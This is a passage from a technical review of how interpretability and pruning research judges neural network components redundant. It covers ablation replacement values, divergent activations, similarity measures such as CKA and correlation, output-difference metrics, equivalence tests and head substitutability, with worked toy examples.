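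On 50,000 images, mean ablation of a single block in the smallest MambaVision model reduced accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average. Shuffled vectors reduced it by almost the same amount, with a 90% interval for the average difference of −0.044 to +0.016 points. The method did detect a difference in DeiT-Small, an attention-only classifier, where mean ablation reduced accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than its shuffled version. In MambaVision, a drop in accuracy after removing one block is therefore weak evidence that the network needed that block's particular output. However, the single-block drops were small, and removing all blocks of one type together reduced accuracy far more than the shuffled vectors did.

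Replacement can also hide an effect. *Through the Looking Glass* reports tests on small sets of components selected as responsible for individual predictions of a language model. Replacing such a set changed the prediction in 81% of cases with zeros, 74% with means and 75% with resampled values, so the choice of value made little difference. The choice mattered much more in the opposite experiment, which kept the selected set and replaced everything else. There, 33% of predictions stayed the same with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with resampled values.

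On the zero test, the rest of the model appears redundant for a third of the predictions. Mark Oskin, who wrote the paper, explains that this is misleading because most of what the model writes at a given position lowers the predicted token's logit. Zeroing everything outside the selected set removes these negative contributions along with any positive ones, and can leave the token with a higher logit than in the intact model.

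### Harmless and harmful divergence

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* calls an activation divergent if it lies outside the range the network reaches on natural inputs. Patching can produce a divergent activation even when every copied value is natural. Suppose the natural values of two neurons fill a disc of radius r around the origin, so that (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. Taking the first neuron's value from (r, 0) and the second's from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and therefore outside the disc.

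Such divergence is harmless to many claims if later computation ignores it. Let ψ be the computation after the patch and X the set of activations under study. The behavioural null-space is the set of changes that make no difference to ψ's output:

N(ψ, X) = { v : ψ(h + v) = ψ(h) for every h in X }.

Divergence can be harmful, or "pernicious" in the paper's terms, if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the intervention. The paper gives a small example with three units that read a vector h of four numbers. ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0:

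u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄).

The network chooses class A if u₁ + u₂ + u₃ is positive, and class B otherwise. The natural inputs for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). u₃ is 0 on all four. Adding the difference between the two class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first class-B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which u₁ and u₂ are 0 and u₃ is 0.5. The network switches to class A, as the researcher intended, but through u₃, which never contributes to class A on natural inputs.

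The same vector can produce a false finding of redundancy. Suppose one component writes h₁, h₂ and h₄, and its values on the first class-A input are 1, 0 and 0. Zeroing the component gives (0, 0, 1, 0), and the network switches to class B, so the component matters. But if a researcher happens to substitute 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, the network still chooses class A. The component looks redundant, although the unit that normally supports class A is inactive and u₃ supports it instead.

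A patch can also change behaviour only in contexts that were not tested. In an extended version of the network, the context supplies another number, which can favour a third class, C. With the patch, the network chooses C once this number exceeds 0.75, whereas without the patch it does not choose C at any value below 1. Someone who tested only contexts where the number is below 0.75 would miss the change. The paper calls such changes dormant and recommends testing an intervention in several contexts.

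Whether divergence is harmless also depends on the claim. If a patch changes several intermediate activations but the changes cancel before the output, the divergence does not undermine the claim that the output is the same without the component's normal value, but it does undermine the claim that the later layers carried out the same computation. A patch may therefore support redundancy under a downstream-level criterion but not under a representation-level one. Sometimes a researcher even wants divergence, for instance to check that changes along a direction have no effect on the network.

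Measuring how unusual the patched activation is does not solve the problem. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every benchmark prompt, and switching them off showed which patches depended on them. Among patches that produced the intended answer on a pronoun task, they used two common distance measures to try to identify those that succeeded only through a planted pathway. The measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The misleading patches tended to lie closer to natural activations than the genuine ones.

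A test further downstream worked better. It keeps every later MLP neuron within its range in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the answer's margin disappears. The test scored 0.82 or more when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their ranges. It often failed when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of their values was unnatural.

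In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard patches relied on neurons outside their normal ranges, and none did when the patch copied a whole activation from another prompt. This is some reassurance about counterpart replacement, but the test almost never detected planted pathways that used only unnatural combinations, and Liu and Chen did not study zero ablation.

Comparing positions can give further evidence. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) patched Gemma 3 at two neighbouring token positions. The activations at both positions kept a cosine similarity of about 0.999 with their unpatched values, but patching recovered 24.3% of the model's stated confidence at one position and none at the other. General disruption is unlikely to explain this difference, though one position could still be more sensitive than its neighbour to any change, as Kousar and Zia found for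 blocks.

### What a finding of redundancy must specify

Miller and colleagues list six choices that define an ablation: the size of the units, whether the researcher replaces a whole component or only a connection, the replacement value, the token positions, whether the patch removes or restores the clean signal, and whether it acts on the proposed circuit or on everything else. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same six choices. For a claim of redundancy, the value, its source distribution and the token positions need particular care.

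The term "mean ablation" does not specify the replacement value unless the averaged inputs are also given, as a comment under the forum post *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* points out. Yavuz averaged over other capital questions. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeated its zero-ablation experiments with means over altered versions of the task's prompts. Kousar and Zia used the first 256 images in a fixed random order. If a signal is constant across one of these sets, the mean preserves it, but a mean over a broader set might not, because the signal could vary there.

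Whether a head is judged redundant can depend on which positions are averaged to compute the replacement, as well as on which positions are patched. Suppose a head writes the same vector at the last token of every prompt and nothing elsewhere. A mean computed separately for each position equals the head's original output, so the replacement has no effect and the head looks redundant. In ten-token prompts, a mean pooled over all positions shrinks the vector to a tenth of its size at the last token and adds the same small vector everywhere else. This can change the model's output, so the head may be judged necessary.

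For random replacements, a report should also give the number of draws and whether the compared runs share them, because a difference between runs with different draws could come from the draws. Gong and colleagues state that their means and resampled values came from 96 prompts, pooled over all token positions, and that they drew one replacement per head and kept it fixed across the conditions they compared. On the same task, their ranking of heads by ordinary single ablation scored 0.603 with zeros and 0.753 with means, so a report should also state which replacement value it uses.

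## Representation-level criteria

Under representation-level criteria, a component is redundant if patching it leaves later activations unchanged, or if a second component carries the same information. These two criteria need different measures, and a component can look redundant on one but not the other.

### How far a layer moves the residual stream

Let x_t be the residual stream at token t before a layer, and y_t the stream after it. If a researcher skips the layer, the next one receives x_t instead of y_t. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, measure the difference between the two by their angle, averaged over tokens:

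BI = 1 − E_t[ x_t · y_t / (‖x_t‖ ‖y_t‖) ].

They call this score Block Influence. It reaches 1 if the output is at right angles to the input. Another option is to divide the length of the vector that the layer adds by the length of the stream, ‖y_t − x_t‖ / ‖x_t‖, as Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) do in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*

Suppose the stream is (10, 0). A layer that adds (0, 1) turns it into (10, 1). The cosine between the two is 10/√101 ≈ 0.995, so the score is 0.005, and the relative norm is 0.1. A layer that adds (5, 0) has a relative norm of 0.5 but a score of exactly 0, because the direction stays the same. Most current language models normalize the stream before each layer reads it, so the next layer's input hardly changes. But the stream is now 50% longer, so the vectors that later layers add will turn it less than before, an effect the cosine score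 doesn't measure.

Both measures apply to skipping a layer, which is equivalent to zero ablation. For any other replacement value, the right comparison is between y_t and the stream containing that value.

A low score is also easier to get late in the network. Men and colleagues observe that layers have especially similar inputs and outputs in models that normalize before each layer, and take this as a sign that the deep layers contribute little. Part of the effect arises simply because the stream grows longer with depth. In a model whose stream starts as a vector of length 1, and in which every layer adds another vector of length 1 at right angles to everything before it, the stream has length √k before layer k. The cosine between that layer's input and output is therefore √(k/(k+1)), which is 0.707 for the first layer, 0.953 for the tenth and 0.984 for the thirtieth. Although every layer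 adds an equally long vector in a new direction, each layer from the tenth on exceeds the 95% similarity at which *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* labels late layers idle.

Growth of the stream is only part of the explanation. Csordás and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 70B, the relative norm stays fairly steady through the first half of the layers, drops sharply near the middle and rises again in the last few, whereas the imaginary model would show a smooth decline.

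### Whether another component carries the same thing

The simplest way to compare two neurons is to compute the Pearson correlation r between their activations over many tokens. Doubling all of one neuron's activations, or shifting them all by a constant, does not change r. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, count a pair of neurons as redundant if the absolute value of r is above 0.8.

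Taking the absolute value treats a neuron and its exact opposite as equivalent. This makes sense if the researcher can refit the weights that read them, since a minus sign converts one into the other. With fixed weights, the opposite neuron would push later computation the wrong way. *Supernodes and Halos* (2026) therefore sets negative correlations to zero and scores a pair of MLP neurons by

Red = −½ log(1 − r₊²), where r₊ = max(r, 0).

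The score is based on the correlation between the neurons' estimated contributions to the loss, not their raw activations. With natural logarithms, a correlation of 0.8 gives a score of about 0.51, and a correlation of −0.8 gives 0.

Comparing neurons in pairs misses information that several of them hold jointly. If one neuron always equals the sum of 16 independent neurons of equal variance, its correlation with each of them is only 1/√16 = 0.25, although together they determine it exactly. Linear predictability detects such cases. Shah, Olivier and Raj (2020), in *Exploiting Non-Linear Redundancy for Neural Model Compression*, collect a layer's activations in a vector z and look for the matrix A that minimizes

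E ‖z − Az‖², with zeros on the diagonal of A,

so that no neuron can predict itself. The neurons with the smallest errors are the candidates for removal. Shah and colleagues point out that methods which prune weak neurons cannot find this kind of redundancy. Two neurons with large, identical outputs both look important, though one would be enough.

The same idea works for whole components. Let the rows of X and Y be the activations of two components on the same n tokens, with each column's mean subtracted. The share of X that a linear map from Y can explain is

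R² = 1 − min_B ‖X − YB‖²_F / ‖X‖²_F,

where ‖·‖²_F is the sum of the squared entries. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) reports how well other heads predict a head's key vectors in Llama-3.1 8B. On ordinary web text, the median R² was 0.57 for a single predicting head, and the mean was 0.76 for the best five. Before training, the average for a single head was below 0.05, so the overlap is something the model learns.

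Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares how two representations arrange the same inputs relative to one another. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced it for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Its linear version is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F).

The numerator of centered kernel alignment (CKA) is the sum of the products of matching entries in two tables, one for each representation. Each table lists the dot products between all pairs of inputs in that representation. CKA lies between 0 and 1, and the representations can have different widths.

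These measures can disagree completely. Suppose four inputs have activations (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and a layer does one of the following to all four vectors. The correlation column compares each neuron's activations before and after the layer.

| Effect of the layer | Cosine score | Correlation | R² | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| doubles every vector | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| turns every vector by 90° | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
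| multiplies the first entry by 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| adds 10 to the first entry | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If a layer applies the same 90° rotation to every activation vector, the CKA between its input and output is still 1. Skipping the layer would give later layers activations in directions that their weights were not trained to process. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) therefore cautions that a high CKA does not mean a layer acts as an identity map. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) reports both CKA, for the overall arrangement of the samples, and cosine similarity, for the direction of each one.

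The last row matters when choosing a replacement value. Correlation, R² and CKA all subtract the mean, so they cannot detect a constant signal. The twelve neurons in Yavuz's experiment carried such a signal, and the model's answers depended on it.

Kornblith and colleagues consider the lower CKA in the third row an advantage. They argue that a similarity measure should be sensitive to the relative size of different directions because training is. They also prove that a measure invariant to all invertible linear maps cannot distinguish between full-rank representations with at least as many neurons as inputs. R² has a related weakness, since a regression with as many independent predictors as tokens fits any activation perfectly. A high R² is informative only if the tokens far outnumber the predictors.

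### Three definitions in *Skip-It?*

*Skip-It?* (Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2026) studies models that process images and text together, and defines redundancy by treating activations as random variables. U and V are the two activations being compared, such as a hidden state before and after a layer. The distance measure ρ is symmetric, for example one minus the cosine similarity, and ε and t are small tolerances.

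- Geometric redundancy means that the average distance is small: E[ρ(U, V)] < ε.
- Proximal redundancy means that the two are almost always close: P[ρ(U, V) < t] ≥ 1 − ε.
- Informational redundancy means that knowing U leaves almost no uncertainty about V: H(V | U) < ε, where H is conditional entropy.

A fourth definition, functional redundancy, refers to a task and therefore works at the downstream level.

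In the toy network, let the input X be 0 or 1 with equal probability. Cosines are undefined when an activation is 0, so let ρ be the absolute difference. A, B and C have the same activation on both inputs, so the distance between any two of them is always 0 and either one determines the other. All three definitions therefore hold for every pair.

The definitions give different results if B carries 3X instead of X. The distance between A and B is then 0 on half the inputs and 2 on the other half, for an average of 1. Geometric and proximal redundancy both fail for small tolerances, because the average distance is large and the two activations are within 0.1 of each other on only half the inputs. Informational redundancy still holds because A determines B.

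Rare outliers separate the geometric from the proximal definition. Two activations that are equal on 99% of inputs and 50 apart on the rest are close with probability 0.99, but their average distance is 0.5. If the distance can never exceed 1, outliers do less damage. Hartman and colleagues prove that the average is then below ε whenever

P[ρ > t] < (ε − t)/(1 − t).

With t = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, it is enough that fewer than about 5.2% of inputs exceed t.

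The two criteria give similar results on image tokens. When LLaVA 1.5 7B answered general questions about pictures, the average cosine distance between neighbouring layers was 0.025 at layer 4, and 97% of image tokens moved by less than 0.05. At layer 8, the average was 0.073, and only 27% of image tokens moved by less than 0.05.

Hartman and colleagues acknowledge that informational redundancy is of little use for judging layers. A layer's output is a deterministic function of its input, so the input leaves no uncertainty about the output, whatever the layer computes. Even a layer that multiplied two numbers from the prompt would count as redundant. The definition is more useful for comparing tokens, because one token need not determine another.

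### How similarity came to stand for redundancy

Dalvi and colleagues used both CKA and correlation in 2020. They found high CKA between neighbouring layers of the language models BERT and XLNet, except for the last pair of layers. They started from the hypothesis that high similarity implies redundancy, which the CKA comparison did not test.

The correlation measure was tested by training new classifiers on the neurons that remained after grouping. Removing 92% of XLNet's neurons or 85% of BERT's caused no loss of accuracy. But these figures used a distance threshold of 0.7, where distance is 1 − |r|, which corresponds to an absolute correlation of only 0.3. Two neurons with that correlation share 9% of their variance, so they are far from being copies. The classifiers probably did well because they could combine the information left in many neurons.

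With a stricter threshold of 0.3, about 95% of the groups contained neurons from the same layer or adjacent ones. The architecture may partly explain this. A "neuron" in the study is one entry of a layer's output vector, and each layer adds to the vector it receives, so the values of the same entry in successive layers should often be correlated.

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, showed that grouping may not be necessary. They trained a linear classifier on a random 20% of the 2,048 neurons in the next-to-last layer of ResNet50, an image classifier. On CIFAR10, a set of images in ten classes, its accuracy was within 5% of that of a classifier trained on the whole layer. When k was large enough, a random subset of k neurons did about as well as the k directions in which the layer's activations vary most. This suggests that the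 information is spread across the layer, which can happen without any neuron duplicating another.

The number of neurons a researcher could drop depended heavily on the task. A random 10% of the neurons was enough to reach 90% of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR10, but distinguishing 102 kinds of flowers required 80% of the neurons. CKA between the subset and the full layer hardly varied between datasets, so it could not be used to predict this difference.

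In 2024, two groups used similarity to remove whole layers from language models. Men and colleagues ran a model on unlabelled books to score its layers by Block Influence, then deleted the lowest-scoring ones. Llama-2-13B lost less than three points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, when they removed 10 of its 40 layers.

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, looked for a block of n consecutive layers to remove. They compared the block's input and output at the last token by the angular distance

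d = (1/π) arccos(cosine similarity),

which is about 0.10 for a cosine of 0.95. They removed the block with the smallest distance and, in most experiments, repaired the model with a little further training. Their reasoning was that if the stream barely changes across a block, the layer after it will receive nearly the same input without the block. Llama-2-70B could lose up to about half its layers before its accuracy on question answering collapsed, though removing any layers at all harmed performance on mathematical problems.

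"The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers" reports that, after fine-tuning to repair the pruned model, removing the deepest layers except the last one worked nearly as well as choosing a block of layers by angular distance. The success of the pruning is therefore limited evidence that the similarity measure identified the right layers.

### Why the measures remain in use

The main attraction of these measures is that they take little compute. They need no labels and no particular task, and a single forward pass per input supplies all the activations. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (Zhang, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) studies models that reconstruct camera positions and three-dimensional scenes from images. A 48-layer model has 1,176 possible blocks of consecutive layers, and testing the removal of each on 100 scenes would take about 33 GPU-hours at one second per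 scene. Computing CKA between the input and output of every block takes less than an hour.

Singh and Sajjad count correlated neurons to see whether storing weights at lower precision makes neurons more alike. The full-precision version of Phi-2 had more correlated pairs, while precision made only a minor difference in Llama-2-7B. Hartman and colleagues use a small unlabelled sample to decide which layers image tokens can skip, and also check how much the text tokens attend to the image tokens.

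The work on attention heads uses linear predictability to save memory. A language model normally stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens. Storing them for only some heads and reconstructing the rest halved the memory, but average accuracy on five benchmarks fell by 4.5 to 9.9 percentage points, depending on the model. Reconstructing values did more harm than reconstructing keys. Kim and Lim (2026) add in *Functional Depth Is Learned* that two layers with similar representations need not perform the same computation, and that CKA failed to rank blocks by how much harm removing them did in one of their seven models.

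The measures do depend on the sample of inputs, since two neurons may be perfectly correlated on books and unrelated on computer code.

### An unread copy

None of the measures of similarity between activations depends on whether later layers use those activations. In the toy network, the correlation, R² and CKA with A are all 1 for both B and the unused copy C, but only B can replace A.

Measuring the change in the representation fails on C in a different way. If A, B and C are the three entries of a stream, the stream is (1, 1, 1) when X = 1. Zeroing C gives (1, 1, 0). The cosine between the two vectors is 2/√6 ≈ 0.82, so the score is 0.18. Zeroing A gives the same score, so by this measure C is no more redundant than A, even though no later computation uses C.

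Training a new classifier on a network's activations does not settle whether a component is redundant. The classifiers of Dalvi and colleagues and of Nanda and colleagues show that information can be extracted from the activations, but the network's later layers may use different information. Shah and colleagues change the network itself. When they remove a neuron, they adjust the outgoing weights of the neurons that predict it. In one test, they shrank a layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, to almost 1% of its size, and this adjustment kept the change in the next layer's activations to about 2%.

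In the toy network, their method could delete A and B, predict both from C, and give C an outgoing weight of 2. The output would become Y = min(1, 2C), which is correct on both inputs. This compresses the network well, but it adds a connection from C to Y that the original network lacks.

To find out whether the existing layers read a component, a researcher has to intervene and watch them respond. Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B and measured how much the vector added by each later layer changed:

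‖v − v̄‖ / ‖v‖,

where v is the vector that the later layer normally adds and v̄ the one it adds after the skip. They used ten mathematical word problems and took the largest change over all tokens and problems. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model affected later layers much less than skipping one in the first half. The late layers were nevertheless about as important for predicting the current token, presumably because what they write reaches the unembedding directly.

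## Downstream-level criteria: output change and substitution

A component can meet a downstream-level criterion in two ways: its removal hardly changes the output, or another component can repair the damage.

### Removal within a tolerance

Let p_x be the model's distribution over next tokens on input x, and q_x the distribution after a researcher has replaced the component's activation. Given a measure D of the difference between them and a tolerance δ, the component is redundant on a set of inputs if

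E_x[ D(p_x, q_x) ] ≤ δ.

Whether a component is judged redundant depends on D. In the invented example from the background section, the clean run gave Mary a probability of 0.6, John 0.1 and "the" 0.3, and the patch shifted probability from both names to "the". The table adds two patches. The loss is −log p(Mary), which training minimizes, and accuracy depends only on whether Mary is the most probable word.

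| Effect of the patch | Mary, John, "the" | Change in logit difference | KL divergence | Change in loss | Top word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" gains from both names | 0.30, 0.05, 0.65 | 0 | 0.25 | +0.69 | "the" |
| John gains from Mary | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | −1.50 | 0.13 | +0.41 | Mary |
| John gains from "the" | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | −1.10 | 0.22 | 0 | Mary |

With a tolerance of 0.1, the component is redundant by logit difference if the patch moves probability from both names to "the", and by loss if it moves probability from "the" to "John". If the patch moves probability from "Mary" to "John", the component is redundant only by accuracy. KL divergence exceeds the tolerance in every row, but it can be tiny even when the answer changes. For example, if "Mary" has probability 0.45 and "John" 0.44, a patch that swaps these values changes the model's answer to "John", but the KL divergence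 is about 0.0002.

Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most when measures disagree, but they recommend KL divergence for comparing a model's full output. The choice depends on whether the claim is only about the preference between two names or about everything the model predicts on these prompts.

### Floors, ceilings and changed answers

Accuracy can miss damage entirely when a model does very badly or very well. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, zeroed the heads of GPT-2 small one at a time. The model solved none of 200 addition problems, so no ablation could lower its accuracy, and by that measure every head is redundant for addition. The model was 99.5% accurate at completing a repeated list of four words. On a task like this, an ablation can make the right word much less probable but still leave it the most probable word. Huang chose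 five heads using half of the lists and tested them on the other half. Zeroing one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which cuts the probability by about a third. The average for randomly chosen heads was 0.029.

Accuracy and probability can move in opposite directions. In the smallest MambaVision model, Kousar and Zia found that removing one attention block lowered accuracy but raised the average probability of the correct class. They therefore also recorded the correct class's rank among the 1,000 classes, which stays the same if a patch only makes the model more or less confident overall.

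A different problem with a tolerance in KL divergence is that the same value can correspond to very different numbers of changed answers. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 19 language models with 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies. The flip rate, the share of positions at which the most probable token changed, grew roughly with the square root of the mean KL divergence. This is because a small shift of size ε in the logits changes the gap between the top two tokens in proportion to ε, while KL divergence grows with ε².

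The flip rate, the fraction of positions where the top token changes, was 0.130 to 0.565 times the square root of the mean KL divergence, depending on the model and the text. At a mean KL divergence of 0.01, the top token therefore changes at 1.3% to 5.7% of positions. Most of the variation arises because a few tokens with large divergences can produce the same mean as many tokens with small ones.

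Felicio found a steadier relation for total variation,

TV = ½ Σ_t |p(t) − q(t)|,

averaged over positions. The median ratio of the flip rate to total variation was 1.05, and 95% of the copies had ratios between 0.89 and 1.29. Total variation is therefore easier to interpret as a tolerance, at least for compression. Felicio changed weights and stored keys and values across whole models or layers, and patching a single component might give a different ratio.

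Neither KL divergence nor flip rate shows whether the output changes matter for a task. In Felicio's tests on Gemma-3-4B, two pruning methods produced the same KL divergence (0.10) and nearly the same flip rate on mathematical word problems, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

### Averages and worst cases

A patch that raises the logit difference by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half has an average effect of zero, even though it changes every answer's margin. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) points out that changes in logit difference can be positive or negative, unlike KL divergence. Averaging either the absolute change or the KL divergence avoids this cancellation.

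Accuracy has the same weakness, because newly wrong answers can offset newly right ones. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) compares language models with versions that store their weights at lower precision. Accuracy stayed within 1% for most methods, models and tasks, but many individual answers switched between right and wrong. With 4-bit weights, Llama2-70B changed 3% to 8% of its answers in this way.

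Effects can also cancel when averaged across components. Kousar and Zia applied their shuffled-vector comparison to Swin-T, an image classifier. The difference in damage reached 1.25 percentage points for one attention block but averaged 0.07 over all 12 blocks, because it was positive for some blocks and negative for others.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) warns that measuring effects by probability can miss components that work against the right answer. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.01 in a corrupted run. Restoring a component that raises its logit by 2 brings the probability to 0.069, an increase of 0.059. Restoring one that lowers the logit by 2 brings it to 0.001, a decrease of only 0.009. The two components have equal and opposite effects on the logit, but with a tolerance of 0.02 in probability, only the harmful one would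 look redundant.

The average effect can also be small when the effect on a few inputs is large. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, overwrote one layer of GPT-2 Medium with the weights of another and measured the KL divergence on 100 prompts. The mean was similar for layers 4 and 6 (0.042) and layers 4 and 5 (0.036), but the maximum was 1.00 for the first pair and 0.25 for the second.

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) examines the inputs on which known circuits diverge most from the full model, and proves a formula for how many prompts are needed to bound a high percentile of the KL divergence. The number of prompts matters because a small sample can miss rare, large divergences. If 1% of inputs produce a divergence above some value, the chance that n random prompts include none of them is 0.99^n, which is 37% for 100 prompts and falls below 5% only at 299.

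No sample can rule out every exception, but a mathematical proof sometimes can. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, keep a circuit C and fix everything outside it at constant values c. They then use verification software to prove that

‖f_C(z; c) − f(z)‖ ≤ δ for every input z in a region Z,

where f is the full network and f_C the network with everything outside C fixed. The components outside C are then redundant as a group throughout the region, but only for the values c. A second guarantee holds the input fixed and covers every combination of values that the outside components can take on inputs from Z. So far, Hadad and colleagues have applied the method to image models that are standard in verification research.

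### No detected effect and a small effect

A test that finds no significant effect has not shown that the effect is small, because the data may be too noisy to reveal a large one. To support a claim of redundancy, the researcher has to show that the effect lies within the tolerance. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this with two one-sided tests, which check whether the data rule out an effect above +δ and an effect below −δ. It also reports the smallest δ that the data support. For an estimated effect d with standard error s, at the usual 5% level, this is approximately

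δ_min = |d| + 1.645 s.

Suppose the tolerance is 0.05. An estimate of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.03 is not significantly different from zero, but δ_min is 0.069, which exceeds the tolerance, so the data do not establish redundancy. If the estimate is instead 0.010 with a standard error of 0.002, the effect is clearly different from zero but small enough to ignore, because δ_min is only 0.013.

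The tolerance should be chosen independently of the data being tested. Kousar and Zia set theirs at ±0.10 percentage points after a pilot and before their main runs. They acknowledge that an absolute margin favours models whose blocks do little. In the largest MambaVision model, removing a block lowered performance by only 0.11 points on average, so a difference of 0.10 would be nearly as large as the drop itself. They therefore also report differences relative to that drop.

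A result of exactly zero can mean only that the measure is too coarse to detect a change. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes an intervention on Qwen3-8B that left 2,975 of 2,988 measurements of generated text at exactly zero. The paper attributes the zeros to the way the text was generated, since the model always wrote its most probable token and the intervention was usually too weak to change which token that was. It therefore does not count them as evidence of equivalence.

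A null result can also come from an error in the code. Huang found a program that zeroed part of an attention layer's output after the layer had mixed the contributions of all its heads. The measured effects correlated at only 0.057 with those of correct single-head ablation.

### Redundant for which task

Hartman and colleagues include the task in their fourth definition, functional redundancy. With U and V again the activations before and after a layer, and Z the quantity to predict, such as the right answer, the layer is functionally redundant for Z if

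E ‖ E[Z | V] − E[Z | U] ‖² < ε,

where E[Z | U] is the best possible prediction of Z from U. The definition concerns an ideal predictor, which need not resemble the network's own later layers. The layer that turns every vector by 90°, for example, is functionally redundant in this sense because an ideal predictor can undo the rotation, even though the network's later layers may not.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, tested how much the task matters when the network itself has to do the work. They treat pruning as a search for the M layers whose removal does the least damage:

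S* = argmin_{|S| = M} L(D; model without S),

where L is the objective and D the calibration data, the sample used to choose the layers. If redundancy were a fixed property of the trained model, different choices of L and D should lead to much the same layers.

They used seven search methods to remove seven or nine layers from each of three models with about 8 billion parameters. One search objective was perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, on web text from the C4 collection. The other was a loss based on how strongly the model favours the right answers to commonsense questions. The perplexity searches mostly removed a continuous run of layers from the middle and later parts of the model, while the commonsense searches removed more scattered layers.

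The results for Qwen3-8B with nine layers removed, using a search that deletes one layer at a time, show how far the two objectives can diverge:

| Basis for choosing the layers | Mean perplexity on three text collections | Mean accuracy on six reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| nothing removed | 15.6 | 74.1% |
| perplexity on web text | 27.6 | 54.4% |
| commonsense questions | 966.6 | 60.1% |

The model pruned for commonsense questions scores higher on the reasoning tests but is almost useless at predicting ordinary text. Neither set of layers is redundant under a strict tolerance, because removing either one lowers accuracy by at least 14 points. Each is only the least harmful set that the search found for its objective.

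The evidence that redundancy depends on the task is stronger for perplexity than for accuracy. Changing the objective and data often changed perplexity by a factor of ten or more, but it changed mean accuracy by at most 5.8 points. Changing the search method changed accuracy by up to 7.5 points. Kim and colleagues used a single random seed, and they changed the objective and data together, so their experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

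Garcia's results suggest that the choice of text may matter little when the objective stays the same. In Qwen3-8B and Pythia-1.4B, ranking various layer removals by how much they increased perplexity gave nearly the same order on Wikipedia articles as on film reviews, with rank correlations above 0.98. Both kinds of text are ordinary English prose, so the ranking might differ on computer code or another language.

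### Removing one head and rescaling another

A component can fail every removal test and still be substitutable, as in the earlier example Y = (A + B)/2. Chen and colleagues score this kind of replacement with a measure they call Conditional Functional Substitutability.

For an input x, they set the contribution of head i to zero and measure the damage, D_drop, as the KL divergence from the intact model's output. They then multiply the contribution of another head j in the same layer by a factor α, let the later layers respond, and search for the α that leaves the least damage:

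D*_{i→j}(x) = min_α D( y(x), y(x; i removed, j × α) )

S_{i→j}(x) = 1 − D*_{i→j}(x) / D_drop(x).

A score of 1 means head j repairs all the damage, and 0 means it repairs none. Chen and colleagues tried 31 values of α between 0 and 3 in their main tests on image classifiers.

Suppose a model chooses only between Mary and John, and its logit difference is 2.0. Head i contributes 1.0, head j contributes 0.25 and everything else contributes 0.75. Removing i lowers the logit difference to 1.0 and Mary's probability from 0.881 to 0.731, a KL divergence of 0.0671. The best allowed factor for j is 3, which brings the logit difference back to 1.5 and reduces the KL divergence to 0.0149. The score is

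S_{i→j} = 1 − 0.0149/0.0671 = 0.78.

In the other direction, multiplying i by 1.25 fully compensates for the loss of j, so S_{j→i} = 1.

The score is limited as a test of redundancy because α can be 0, so switching off a head that opposes the right answer also counts as substitution. Suppose i contributes 1.0, j contributes −0.25 and everything else contributes 1.25, so the total is again 2.0. Removing i lowers the total to 1.0, and switching off j as well raises it to 1.25. The score is 0.47, although j supplies nothing that i supplied.

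The score is also undefined when removing head i does no damage, and Chen and colleagues exclude cases where D_drop is below 0.00001. In the OR network, D_drop is zero for A, so the pair has no score even though B is a perfect substitute. The score applies only to the damage that remains after the network compensates on its own. Finding components that already compensate requires another kind of experiment, such as Gong and colleagues' conditional co-ablation.

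### Which heads can replace which

Chen and colleagues tested six heads in each of 12 layers of an image classifier on 12 images, with five possible substitutes for each head. When they chose the best substitute and the best α for every image, the average score was 0.37, which means almost two thirds of the damage was left unrepaired. Choosing the substitute at random or by simpler rules, but still using the best α, gave averages between 0.20 and 0.26.

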